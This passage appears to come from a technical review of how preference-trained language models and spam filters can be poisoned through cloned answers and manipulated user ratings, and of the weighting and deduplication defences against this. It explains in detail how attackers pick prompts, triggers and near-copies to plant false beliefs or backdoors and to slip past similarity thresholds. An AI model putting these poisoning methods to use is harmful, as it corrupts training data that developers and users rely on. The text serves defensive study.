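Distance here means distance between the answers' embeddings. The definition assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the whole population of raters. Otherwise, a new answer might legitimately change the scores because its votes contain new information.

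The standard regularised method fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues prove it with an example in which 40% of raters rank three answers a, b, c; another 30% rank them c, a, b; and the remaining 30% rank them b, c, a. Votes are slightly noisy, so a rater picks their favourite over their second choice about 91% of the time. Summed over the set, a's win rates come to 1.59 and b's to 1.50. Adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead, 2.14 to 2.04. Because the copy is at distance zero from the original, the method fails for every choice of ε.

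Combining the votes of exact copies before training is an easy remedy. It works in Procaccia and colleagues' version of the loss because that loss uses the win rate for each pair and ignores the number of votes behind it. Near-copies need a different remedy, since a fixed cut-off for merging would always leave some answers just outside it.

Their repair gives each answer a weight according to how much of the answer space it represents. Take the space of all possible answers and assign every point in it to the nearest answer in the data. An answer's weight is the share of the space that it receives. An unusual answer with no close neighbours gets a large region, while two near-copies have to divide one region between them. The weights then enter the loss:

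−Σ w(x) × w(y) × P(x beats y) × ln Q(x beats y) + (λ/2) × Σ w(x) × r(x)²

Here w(x) is the weight of answer x, P is the win rate in the data and Q is the chance of winning that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The first sum runs over all ordered pairs of answers. The result is a ranking by weighted average win rate, in which beating a crowded cluster counts about as much as beating a single answer.

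In the example with A, B and C, suppose each answer originally represents a third of the space. When C's clone is added, it and C each get a sixth. A's weighted win rate is still 56.7% and B's is still 55.0%, so A stays in first place.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each rater's opinion changes gradually with distance. The safe distance ε can depend on the answers already in the set, and the proof covers one addition at a time. An attacker who adds 200 near-copies could cause 200 small shifts, and the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that their total stays small.

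### The "Describe Paris" experiment

To see the effect in a neural network, Procaccia and colleagues trained preference models on answers to a single request, "Describe Paris." OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the answers, each focused on food, art or romance. The same model also simulated the raters, following instructions about their tastes.

| Share of raters | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
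|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

For each comparison, the researchers drew two topics at random, had the model write a new answer on each, and asked one randomly chosen type of rater to pick between them. They collected 1,000 comparisons this way. They then built a second set of 1,000, keeping the raters' tastes the same but adding a fourth topic, "restaurants", that was nearly a copy of food.

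The standard method gave romance the highest average score on the original data. On the data with restaurants, it gave art the highest score.

The tastes in the table explain why. If each simulated rater had followed them strictly, romance would have beaten art 70% of the time, art would have beaten food 70% of the time, and food would have beaten romance 60% of the time. Romance has the best average win rate of the three. Adding restaurants gives art a second opponent it beats easily and romance a second opponent it usually loses to, so art overtakes romance. Majority labels wouldn't have solved the problem, because each of the original three topics would win one contest and lose one, and adding restaurants would give art a second win.

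With the weighted method, the average scores barely changed between the two sets, and romance still ranked first. Calculating the weights exactly is impractical in a space with 1,500 dimensions, so the researchers estimated them by drawing 100,000 random points and counting how many fell nearest to each answer. The simplest region to draw from is a cube, but it may contain many points that correspond to no sensible answer. They therefore also tried a region closer to the actual answers, and romance ranked first there too.

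The experiment shows that clones can change the winner in a trained network as well as in an equation. It gives little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose tastes that form a circle, simulated the raters, and used only one question. They note that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so neatly into topics. "Restaurants" is also a looser kind of clone than the theory describes, since a text about restaurants can differ considerably from one about food.

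Procaccia and colleagues name both adversarial manipulation and accidental repetition as causes of unbalanced data. But their experiment tests only the effect of repetition, because all the votes on the added answers came from the same population as the other votes.

### Where the repair falls short

The theory assumes many votes on every pair of answers. A chatbot usually writes new answers for each comparison, so most answers appear in only one comparison and most pairs are never compared. The Paris experiment had this problem too, but the neural network avoided it by learning from similar answers together. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers before training and treating each group as one answer. That would give each group more votes, but somebody would have to decide which answers belong together.

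The method also needs a distance that matches what raters care about. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the choice of embedding, distance and space. The designer therefore has to specify when two answers count as close, instead of finding duplicates. If two medical answers differ only in a decimal point in the dose, an embedding may place them almost together, although a careful rater would strongly prefer one. The method would then treat useful disagreement as redundancy. An attacker might also find rewordings that mean the same thing to a rater but lie far apart in the embedding, and each would get substantial weight.

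Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, found a more specific flaw, which is that near neighbours can receive very different weights. In Procaccia and colleagues' own illustration, three answers sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, and the answer at (1, 1) gets a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy is added at (0.9, 1), the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-copy gets 0.395. The imbalance grows as the near-copy moves closer, and at (0.99, 1) the original would keep only 0.0025. If the two coincided exactly, they would suddenly share the region equally, with about 0.19 each.

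This imbalance is harmless if honest raters judge both answers, because their votes on the near-copy match those on the original, but it could matter a great deal if an attacker supplies the votes on the near-copy. In the square, a comparison involving the near-copy at (0.9, 1) counts about sixteen times as much as the same comparison involving the original. A preference model that gives similar texts similar scores would therefore follow the attacker's votes much more closely than the honest ones. Berriaud and Wattenhofer mention data poisoning as a reason to want equal weights among close neighbours, since carefully placed near-copies could otherwise take all the weight from the originals. Nobody appears to have tested this attack on a preference model. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because poisoned votes violate its assumption of representative data.

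Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose a different weighting scheme, which they developed mainly for combining the tasks in a benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. Their scheme gives close neighbours similar weights, and adding a clone changes only the weights near it. Ideally, a cluster's total weight would also stay almost the same however many clones joined it, but they had to give up this stronger property. They show that any scheme that has it and gives equal weights to answers in symmetrical positions will sometimes give one of two almost identical points twice the weight of the other. The user still has to choose how to measure distance.

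Near-copies can cause problems even when the weights are reasonable, because a real preference model calculates all its scores with the same parameters and so can't set each one independently. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains an example, built by Ge and colleagues in 2024, in which a model ranks two answers in the opposite order to the one every rater prefers.

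Each answer in the example is a point with two coordinates, x and y. One group of raters prefers answers with a high x + y, and the other prefers answers with a low x. With suitable group sizes, the best linear model scores answers by x alone, giving higher scores to higher x. If every answer is then given a near-copy, the answer at (0, 0) might have one at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this near-copy to the original, the first because its x + y is higher and the second because its x is lower, but the model scores it lower because its x is lower. Ranking two such close answers wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, while changing the model to rank them correctly would worsen its fit to larger differences between other answers.

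This could happen to a slightly corrected version of an answer. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can also occur with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of fixed width whose parameters have suitable limits. For linear models, they show that choosing the comparisons carefully can prevent it under idealised conditions, in which the differences between compared answers point evenly in all directions and have equal lengths. User feedback is unlikely to meet these conditions unless the developer resamples it heavily.

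Another approach is to avoid average win rates. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), an analysis of leaderboards for AI models, observes that a majority comparison between two models doesn't depend on which other models are on the list, whereas a mean win rate does. But majorities can form a cycle, as in the Paris example, and then they don't provide a ranking.

Maximal lotteries handle circular preferences by choosing answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other mix of answers would beat the chosen mix on average. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models and trains directly on pairwise preferences without reducing them to scores. Halpern and colleagues report that exact clones don't affect maximal lotteries, but near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

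Clone weights do not counter repeated votes on a single pair. If A and B are the only answers, the weights multiply every vote on the pair by the same amount, so the vote ratio stays the same. Forty false votes for the trailing answer still turn a 70 to 30 lead into a tie. To prevent this, a developer would have to limit how much each contributor's votes count, but the weighted method has no information about who cast them.

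## Steering a language model through user ratings

A chatbot writes the answers that its users rate, so an attacker has to get it to state a falsehood before rewarding it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker can still teach a model something false using only prompts and ratings. A few hundred ratings changed which of two statements a model picked. The same ratings had little effect on the model's answers to open questions, except when the target was insecure code.

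### Why an uncertain answer is worth rating

The attacker needs a prompt that makes the model give the false answer only some of the time. Hillel and colleagues wrote prompts that contained a true statement and a false one and left the choice to chance. The simulated attacker gave a thumbs up when the model picked the false statement and a thumbs down when it picked the true one. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B picked the false statement 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B 68% of the time. GPT-5, which the researchers used only to check that the prompts worked on a stronger model, picked it 43% of the time.

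They trained mainly with KTO, the method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Its loss for one rated answer is

1 − σ(f × β × (r − z₀))

Here σ(u) is 1/(1 + e^−u), and f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. r is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability of giving this answer to the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model before this round of training. The constant β sets how strongly r counts, and z₀ measures how far the model has moved from the reference overall. For an answer rated thumbs up, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give that answer.

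How far one rating moves the model depends on p, the probability that the model gives the false answer to that prompt. When the model chooses between two statements, a thumbs up on the false one raises its log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p, just as a "spam" label does in a logistic spam filter. But the attacker can give that thumbs up only when the false answer appears, which happens with probability p. The average increase per prompt is therefore proportional to p × (1 − p).

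| Chance of the false answer | Push from one thumbs up | Average push per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A prompt that splits the answers evenly between true and false gives the attacker, on average, about 25 times as much push toward the false answer as one that produces the false answer 1% or 99% of the time. Also giving a thumbs down to the true answer doubles the average push whatever the split, so an even split is still best. If the service caps ratings but not prompts, the attacker gets more push per rating from a prompt that rarely produces the false answer, but has to discard many attempts.

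Hillel and colleagues also explain the attack by saying that it selects prompts where r starts near zero. But if the reference is the model before training, r starts at zero for every prompt, so this can't be what sets the selected prompts apart.

The effect of the reward also has to carry over from a contrived prompt to ordinary questions. In one version of the attack, the attacker added an ordinary question to the end of the prompt, so that the rewarded answer directly followed words a later user might type.

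### Picking a false statement and writing one

The main runs trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. The attacker's targets included making the model treat an invented animal as real, produce false financial headlines, and write code that skips a security check when connecting to a website.

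For comparison, Hillel and colleagues trained the model on 200 examples that an attacker with access to the dataset had written directly. Each example paired an ordinary question with the false answer.

| Target and type of attack | Picks the false or unsafe option | Produces it in an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, ratings only | 51% | Little effect |
| Invented animal, ratings only, question added to prompt | 65% | Little effect |
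| Invented animal, attacker writes the examples | 97% | 93% |
| Financial news, ratings only | 81% | Little effect |
| Insecure code, ratings only | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model picked the false claim about the animal 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. The multiple-choice test offers two options, so random guessing would score 50%. The rise from 5% to 51% is large, but it is consistent with the model having no preference between the two options. The results of 65% and 81% are better evidence that the model came to favour the falsehood.

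The multiple-choice scores may also be partly due to wording the model saw in training. Hillel and colleagues say they split their questions and answers into training and test sets, but their configuration files list the same file of invented facts for both.

In open-ended tests, the model answered a plain question and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the planted claim. The researchers tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with poison shares of 10%, 30% and 40%. For the invented animals and the financial news, the model still gave its usual answers. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, it gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues don't state which topic that run used. They expect more poisoned examples to close the gap, but a single preliminary run with half the data poisoned is weak evidence for that.

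Insecure code was the exception, and Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because a model more readily learns to prefer something it already does occasionally than to accept a new concept that contradicts what it knows. Novelty can't be the whole explanation, though, because after training on 200 directly written examples, the model described the invented animal as real in 93% of open-ended answers. The ratings-only attack also used 200 examples to teach this claim, but it rewarded the claim only after a contrived prompt. Much of what the model learned seems to have applied only to prompts of that kind.

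Some of the gap between the two tests may also come from the training settings. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a fifth and trained on the data three times instead of once. They did this to stop the model from collapsing under KTO.

The attack was also much weaker under DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. With the same prompts and 10% poisoned pairs, Hillel and colleagues report that the model picked the false claim "in 11% relative to model prior to any fine tuning." This could mean that it picked the claim 11% of the time or 11 percentage points more often than before. The model produced the claim in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but either reading of the 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The result shows little more than that DPO doesn't block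 the attack completely.

The model's general ability hardly changed in any of these runs. When the attacker wrote the examples, for instance, its score on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge test, fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

### A few claims, repeated

The poisoned examples in this study were mostly copies and near-copies. Hillel and colleagues started from six one-line claims, two about invented animals and four about financial news. In their published configuration for one of the animals, a language model adds ten more invented details to the claim and writes five ordinary statements for contrast. A script then combines these texts with a few wordings of the question and cycles through the entries until it has filled the quota, so a set of two hundred examples is bound to repeat many of the same sentences.

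Varying the contrived prompt made little difference. Using several wordings instead of one raised success in open-ended tests by about 2.5% and made no statistically significant difference in multiple-choice tests. Hillel and colleagues didn't test the attack with fewer repeated claims and more distinct ones.

The feedback was simulated too. Hillel and colleagues describe the rated answers as samples from the model, but the script described in their appendix takes answers from prepared files and assigns the ratings by rule. No real users took part, and the researchers didn't attack a live service or test any defence, such as removing duplicates, filtering the prompts or limiting the ratings from one account. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

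### Poison count and poison share

In the tests with financial news, Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. Before training, the model picked the false headline 34% of the time. This rose to 81% after training with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000 clean ones, and to 73% with 100 among 10,000. Halving the poison count and cutting its share from 10% to 1% therefore lowered the rate by only eight percentage points. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the poison count. They argue that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most clean examples push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the effect.

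The largest experiments on this question come from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. They first poisoned pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after the trigger.

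The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

Souly and colleagues then poisoned fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In one test, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success. The researchers fitted a formula to these results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

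Training settings mattered more than dataset size. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed to push the attack's success rate past 80% rose from 20 to 90 in a dataset of 1,000 examples. In a pretraining test, poisoned examples worked less well when a training batch contained many of them. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. If they are right, copies scattered through the training data would be more effective than the same number bunched together.

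These experiments didn't include training on ratings or preferences, so the best direct evidence on ratings is Hillel and colleagues' test. It used up to 10,000 clean examples, far fewer than the million in Meta's heart data.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) relate success to the poison share, which seems at first to contradict the finding about count. They altered pairs in a public preference dataset so that the preferred answer mentioned a chosen name, such as Tesla, whenever the prompt ended with a trigger sentence. They varied the share of altered pairs from 0.01% to 5% and trained the models with DPO. The logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly linearly with the share. For Llama-3-8B, their fitted line implies that the model names Tesla in 0.25% of triggered answers at a share of 1%, in 4.5% at 3% and in 79% at 5%. The line can't continue much further, since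 it would pass 100% at a share of 5.2%.

But Fu and colleagues altered pairs in a dataset of fixed size, so doubling the share of altered pairs also doubled their number. Their results can't show whether the share or the number mattered, and they are compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding.

Another of their tests suggests that neither number is enough to predict whether an attack will work. They kept the poison share at 3% and changed only the trigger. Llama-3-8B named Tesla in about 6% more of its answers when the trigger was "What do you think?", about 7% more when it was the word "please," and 97% more when it was a computer command that looked out of place in the conversation. Fu and colleagues note that triggers that don't fit their surroundings tend to work better. This is probably because clean prompts often contain "please" but almost never contain the command, so little in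 the clean data weakens the link between the command and the name.

### How much honest data opposes the attack

The mathematics of preference models supports this explanation. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many comparisons an attacker has to add to a dataset to give the trained model a chosen behaviour. It assumes that the attacker knows everything about the training and can write pairs of answers with any desired difference between them. In its model of RLHF, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, and training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights.

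A short calculation with this loss shows what clean data does. Call the weights ω and their sum of squares ‖ω‖². For each comparison, let x be the amount by which the model scores the answer marked as better above the other. At the best fit the slope of the loss is zero, and multiplying this condition by ω gives

Sum over all comparisons of x / (1 + e^x) = λ × ‖ω‖²

If the attacker wants training to end at a particular ω, the right-hand side is fixed. Each comparison adds x/(1 + e^x) to the left-hand side, which is at most 0.278, so with no other data the attacker needs at least λ × ‖ω‖² / 0.278 comparisons.

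Existing comparisons can raise or lower this minimum. If the attacker's ω gives equal scores to both answers in a clean comparison, x is zero and the comparison contributes nothing, so any number of such comparisons would leave the minimum unchanged. If ω scores the honestly preferred answer 2 points below the other, the comparison contributes −1.76, and the attacker needs at least six more comparisons to make up for it. If ω scores the honestly preferred answer higher, the comparison helps the attacker.

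The total amount of clean data therefore matters less than the amount that opposes the attacker's goal, as in the earlier spam example.

Nika and colleagues' bounds on the number of comparisons depend partly on the size of the existing dataset. This is consistent with a near-constant poison count, because the bounds also have to cover clean data that opposes the target. The clean data in Souly and colleagues' experiments never contained the trigger, so almost none of it could oppose the backdoor.

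Souly and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of opposing data when they tried to remove backdoors. One poisoned Llama model needed about 100,000 unrelated clean examples before its backdoor nearly disappeared. For the GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. The gap is very large, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because the models and backdoors differed.

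This suggests that obscure topics are the easiest targets for attacks through user ratings, just as rare words are in a spam filter. None of these studies tested this by varying the amount of honest feedback on the attacked topic.

Nika and colleagues also compared RLHF with DPO. The same calculation works for DPO if ‖ω‖² is replaced by the squared distance between the target model's parameters and the reference model's, so the minimum number of poisoned pairs grows with the square of that distance. They conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference than RLHF does, and that this difference grows as the target gets further from the reference. That fits Hillel and colleagues' weak result with DPO, although real language models are much more complicated than those in the theory. Nika and colleagues didn't analyse KTO.

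### Attackers who write the answers

Most research on poisoned preference data gives the attacker more control than a chatbot user has. In RankPoison, an attack that Wang, Wu and colleagues published in 2023, the attacker leaves the answers unchanged and reverses some of the preference labels. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues inserted new pairs of answers. An outside contractor who writes or labels training data might be able to do either, but someone who only rates a chatbot's answers can't insert text of their own.

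Fu and colleagues also let the attacker write the preferred answers. They tested 21 models with 3% of the pairs poisoned and found that the effect varied widely. On average across four names or topics, the attack made triggered answers mention the target about 82 percentage points more often in Qwen-1.5-14B, but less than one point more often in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models weren't consistently safer. The effect also varied by target within a single model. Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 86 points more often but Tesla only 6.

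A more recent test of DPO shows that a model can learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly and still seldom act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to make negative remarks about AI whenever a prompt concerned AI, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. They poisoned 10% of the pairs, so that the preferred answer contained such a remark and the rejected answer gave similar information without it.

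| Model | Favours the poisoned answer in training pairs, before and after | Makes negative remarks on new prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because DPO trains the model on the relative probability of two answers. Suppose a model gives a poisoned answer with probability 0.1%, the rejected answer with probability 1%, and some other answer the rest of the time. Training could cut the rejected answer's probability to 0.01% and leave the poisoned answer's at 0.1%. The model would then favour the poisoned answer ten to one in a direct comparison, but would still give it only 0.1% of the time.

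The same reasoning may help explain why Hillel and colleagues found large effects in multiple-choice tests and small ones in open-ended answers. A choice between two options measures only which one the model gives a higher probability, whereas in an open-ended answer the model could write many things other than the false claim.

However, DPO isn't reliably safe. Fu and colleagues also used it, and their attack succeeded in most triggered answers from some models. Their trigger was a fixed sentence, while Wu and colleagues' was a topic, which may be harder for a model to link to one behaviour. Wu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so chance could explain some of the difference between their two models.

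In separate experiments, Wu and colleagues compared exact copies with near-copies. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers without ratings. The poisoned data trained Qwen2.5-3B to give the first option in a multiple-choice question whenever the option labels had a certain format. One training set contained 50 poisoned questions, each repeated four times, and another contained paraphrases of 50 poisoned questions. Both had about 200 poisoned examples among 20,000. The attack succeeded 56% of the time with the exact copies and more than 92% of the time with the paraphrases. The gap narrowed as the share of poisoned examples increased.

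Paraphrasing didn't always help. In another task, the model had to learn to label any text about AI as negative. When Wu and colleagues used 100 poisoned texts that they had written separately, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. When they produced about 200 examples by repeating or paraphrasing 50 texts, it succeeded less than 8% of the time. They suggest that the 50 texts covered too narrow a range of AI topics for the model to apply the rule to new ones. When they expanded 250 texts to about 1,000 examples, the attack succeeded every time.

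## Removing copies and near-copies

Deduplication removes or merges copies, and sometimes near-copies, before training. It would have cut Wu and colleagues' 200 repeated questions to the 50 distinct ones. A program that detects only identical text would have removed nothing from their paraphrased set, which was the more effective poison. The developer must therefore decide how similar two inputs must be to count as copies, and whether the label and the account must match too.

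### Identical text

To find exact copies, a program first normalises each text, for example by converting it to lower case, collapsing repeated spaces and removing parts that change automatically, such as an email's message ID. It then computes a hash, a short code of fixed length. Identical texts always have the same hash, and with a good hash function such as SHA-256, different texts almost never do. The program stores each hash, so it can check a new input with one lookup.

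The stored hashes need to cover earlier rounds of training too. Otherwise, someone can send one copy a week to a filter that retrains weekly, and the copies will go undetected because no batch contains two of them. For comparisons between two answers, the program should put the answers in a fixed order before hashing, because "A beat B" and "B lost to A" are the same judgement.

Changing one character changes the hash, unless normalisation removes the difference. Stronger normalisation catches more copies but also makes more mistakes. Replacing every number with a placeholder would merge spam emails that differ only in an invented order number, but it would also merge an invoice for $50 with one for $5,000.

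Exact matching is especially weak for chatbot ratings. A chatbot usually words its answer differently each time, so an attacker who asks the same question 80 times gets 80 near-copies without any extra work. Hashing only the prompt would catch the repeated question, but it would also group the ratings of everyone who asked it.

Simple hashing left many near-copies in two well-known collections of training text. The developers of C4, a set of web pages, removed paragraphs with matching hashes, and the developers of RealNews, a set of news articles, removed articles whose first 100 characters matched. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) still found that 3.04% of the examples in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews were near-duplicates. Many of the near-duplicates in C4 were pages made from templates that differed only in names, places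 or dates. Many of those in RealNews were stories that had appeared on several sites with slightly different formatting.

### Overlapping text

A program can catch such near-copies by measuring how much text they share. It breaks each text into overlapping sequences of words and compares the two sets of sequences, A and B, with the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index divides the number of sequences that appear in both texts by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 when the two sets of sequences are identical and 0 when they have none in common.

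"Claim your free prize today by clicking the link below" and a version with "now" instead of "today" differ by one word. Each has eight three-word sequences, three of which include the changed word. The two texts therefore share five of 11 distinct sequences, which gives a Jaccard index of 5/11, or 0.45. With five-word sequences, they share only one of 11, and the index falls to 0.09.

Calculating the index for every pair in a set of a million texts would take about 500 billion comparisons. MinHash, which *SEDD* (2025) describes as a standard approach to finding approximate duplicates, avoids most of these comparisons. It applies a hash function to every sequence in a text and keeps the smallest result. Across two texts, each distinct sequence is equally likely to produce the smallest result, and the texts' minimums match only if both contain that sequence, so the chance of a match equals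 the Jaccard index.

One match is weak evidence, so the program repeats this with many hash functions. Lee and colleagues used 9,000, divided into 450 groups of 20, and looked more closely at a pair only if all 20 results matched in at least one group. For two texts with a Jaccard index of s, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This gives 99.5% for an index of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and under 2% for 0.6, so the method finds nearly all pairs above the intended threshold and skips most of the others. Lee and colleagues then calculated the actual index for each remaining pair and required both it and the pair's edit similarity to be above 0.8. An edit similarity above 0.8 roughly means that one text can be changed into the other by editing less than a fifth of its tokens.

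An attacker can get below this threshold with few changes. A 200-word email has 196 five-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. Four well-spaced changes leave the index at 0.81, but a fifth lowers it to 0.77, so the program treats the email as new although only 2.5% of its words have changed.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these emails but would also merge inputs that need separate labels. Even at an edit similarity of about 0.8, Lee and colleagues matched web pages that used the same template but described different procedures at two hospitals. Dropping one of those pages does little harm when a developer is training a language model to write. But a user who reports one hospital's email as spam has not judged a similar email from the other hospital.

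Matches can also form chains. If A matches B and B matches C, Lee and colleagues put all three in one cluster, even if A and C fall below the similarity threshold. Their largest cluster in C4 had 250,933 examples.

Word overlap can also be a poor measure of whether two inputs have the same effect on the model. The SpamBayes filter counts words but ignores their order. Exact matching would have reduced the identical emails in the dictionary attack to one, but the attacker could have shuffled the word list in each email. The emails would then share almost no five-word sequences but still have the same effect on the filter. For such a filter, the program should compare sets of single words.

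A similar problem arises with chatbot conversations. Suppose two 500-word conversations end with the same 50-word answer but have nothing else in common. Their Jaccard index is only about 0.05, so a program that compares whole conversations would treat two ratings of the same answer as unrelated. Comparing only the final prompt and answer would catch the repetition, but would ignore earlier messages that may explain why an honest user liked the answer.

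### Paraphrases

A paraphrase may share hardly any five-word sequences with the original. To find it, a program can measure the distance between the two texts' embeddings and treat the texts as duplicates if that distance is below a chosen threshold.

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to remove "semantic duplicates", pairs that are similar in meaning but not identical. On part of LAION, a large web dataset, it removed 50% of the data with little loss of performance and roughly halved training time. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applied the same approach to the training data for a set of video models. It sorted the video embeddings into 10,000 clusters and calculated distances only within each cluster, which saved a great deal of computation. Keeping only the highest-resolution video from each set of duplicates removed about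 30% of the training data.

If the program sorts inputs into clusters first and compares only those within the same cluster, it misses near-copies that fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary.

The distance threshold involves the same trade-off as the Jaccard threshold, but its errors are harder to predict. A threshold that is too strict misses thorough rewordings, while one that is too loose merges texts on the same topic with different meanings, such as the two medical answers from the earlier example that differed only in dose. Removing half of a web dataset may do little harm to an image model, but this doesn't show that a spam filter could lose half its user reports, because the number of reports is itself evidence in a way that the number of copies of a web photograph usually isn't.

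### What has to match

Once the program has found matching inputs, the developer must choose the key, the set of fields that must match before the program merges two records. In the earlier spam example, honest users gave one email 90 "spam" labels and 10 "not spam" labels. The table shows how many labels of each kind remain under three keys, and the probability of spam that a model would learn from them. It assumes that each honest user labelled the email once.

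| Fields that must match | Honest labels only | 80 false copies from one account | One false label from each of 80 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 90 to 10 (90%) | 90 to 90 (50%) | 90 to 90 (50%) |
| Input and label | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| Input, label and account | 90 to 10 (90%) | 90 to 11 (89%) | 90 to 90 (50%) |

Merging examples that share both input and label erases the honest majority. It leaves the model at 50%, which an attacker would otherwise have needed 80 false copies to achieve. Even if all 100 honest users had chosen "spam," a single false label would produce a tie. In a preference model, the same mistake would turn a vote of 70 to 30 into one of 1 to 1, and the fitted difference between the two answers would drop from 0.85 to zero.

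Merging by input alone leaves one record, so the developer needs a rule for choosing its label. Keeping the first label favours spammers, who know when their campaign starts and can report the email before anyone else. Keeping the latest label favours whoever reports last. A majority vote is safer, but 81 false copies would still reverse the result unless the developer first limits each account to one vote.

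Adding the account ID to the deduplication key reduces one account's 80 copies to a single label, while still counting matching labels from different users. The developer has to do this before removing user IDs from the data. Keeping only an account's latest label for each input also helps, because otherwise a user who corrects a mistake is counted as supporting both labels.

The choice of key matters most for large spam campaigns. If a million people report the same message, merging by input and label reduces their reports to one, which a single false report can cancel. Spammers often personalise messages, so exact matching may find no copies. If the developer then switches to near-copy matching, the whole campaign would merge into one report unless the key included the reporting account, which would preserve the million reports.

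Removing near-copies can also discard labels from honest contributors, because one person may have good reason to label many similar inputs. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) describes people who update tax documents each month or keep refining the same project plan with a chatbot. If such a user rates every answer, near-copy matching could reduce a year of separate judgements to one. A looser matching threshold makes this more likely.

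The attacker can still get around the third key by spreading identical labels over many accounts, as in the last column, or by using one account and changing each copy enough to fall below the similarity threshold. Eighty such near-copies remain separate records, and if the model treats them much like the original, the result is again close to 50%.

Near-copy matching can also let an attacker replace honest users' reports if the key doesn't include the account, because the program keeps only one version of each email. If it keeps the longest, an attacker could take a phishing email that honest users have reported, remove the dangerous link, add a few harmless words and report the new version as spam. The program would keep the attacker's version, and the filter wouldn't be trained on the link. Nobody appears to have tested this attack, but keeping all the versions and dividing the weight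 among them would prevent it.

### Keeping a smaller count

A developer can compromise between keeping one copy and keeping them all by storing a single record with a label weight that grows more slowly than the number of copies. One option is to cap the weight so that copies beyond the twentieth, for example, add nothing. Another is to use a weight of 1 + ln k for k copies, which gives 1 for one copy, 3.3 for ten, 5.6 for a hundred and 14.8 for a million.

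The result depends on where the developer applies the rule. Applying it separately to the "spam" and "not spam" counts gives these probabilities of spam for the same email:

| Weight for k copies of a label | Honest labels only | 80 false labels added | 800 false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 + ln k | 62% | 50% | 42% |
| k, up to 20 | 67% | 50% | 50% |

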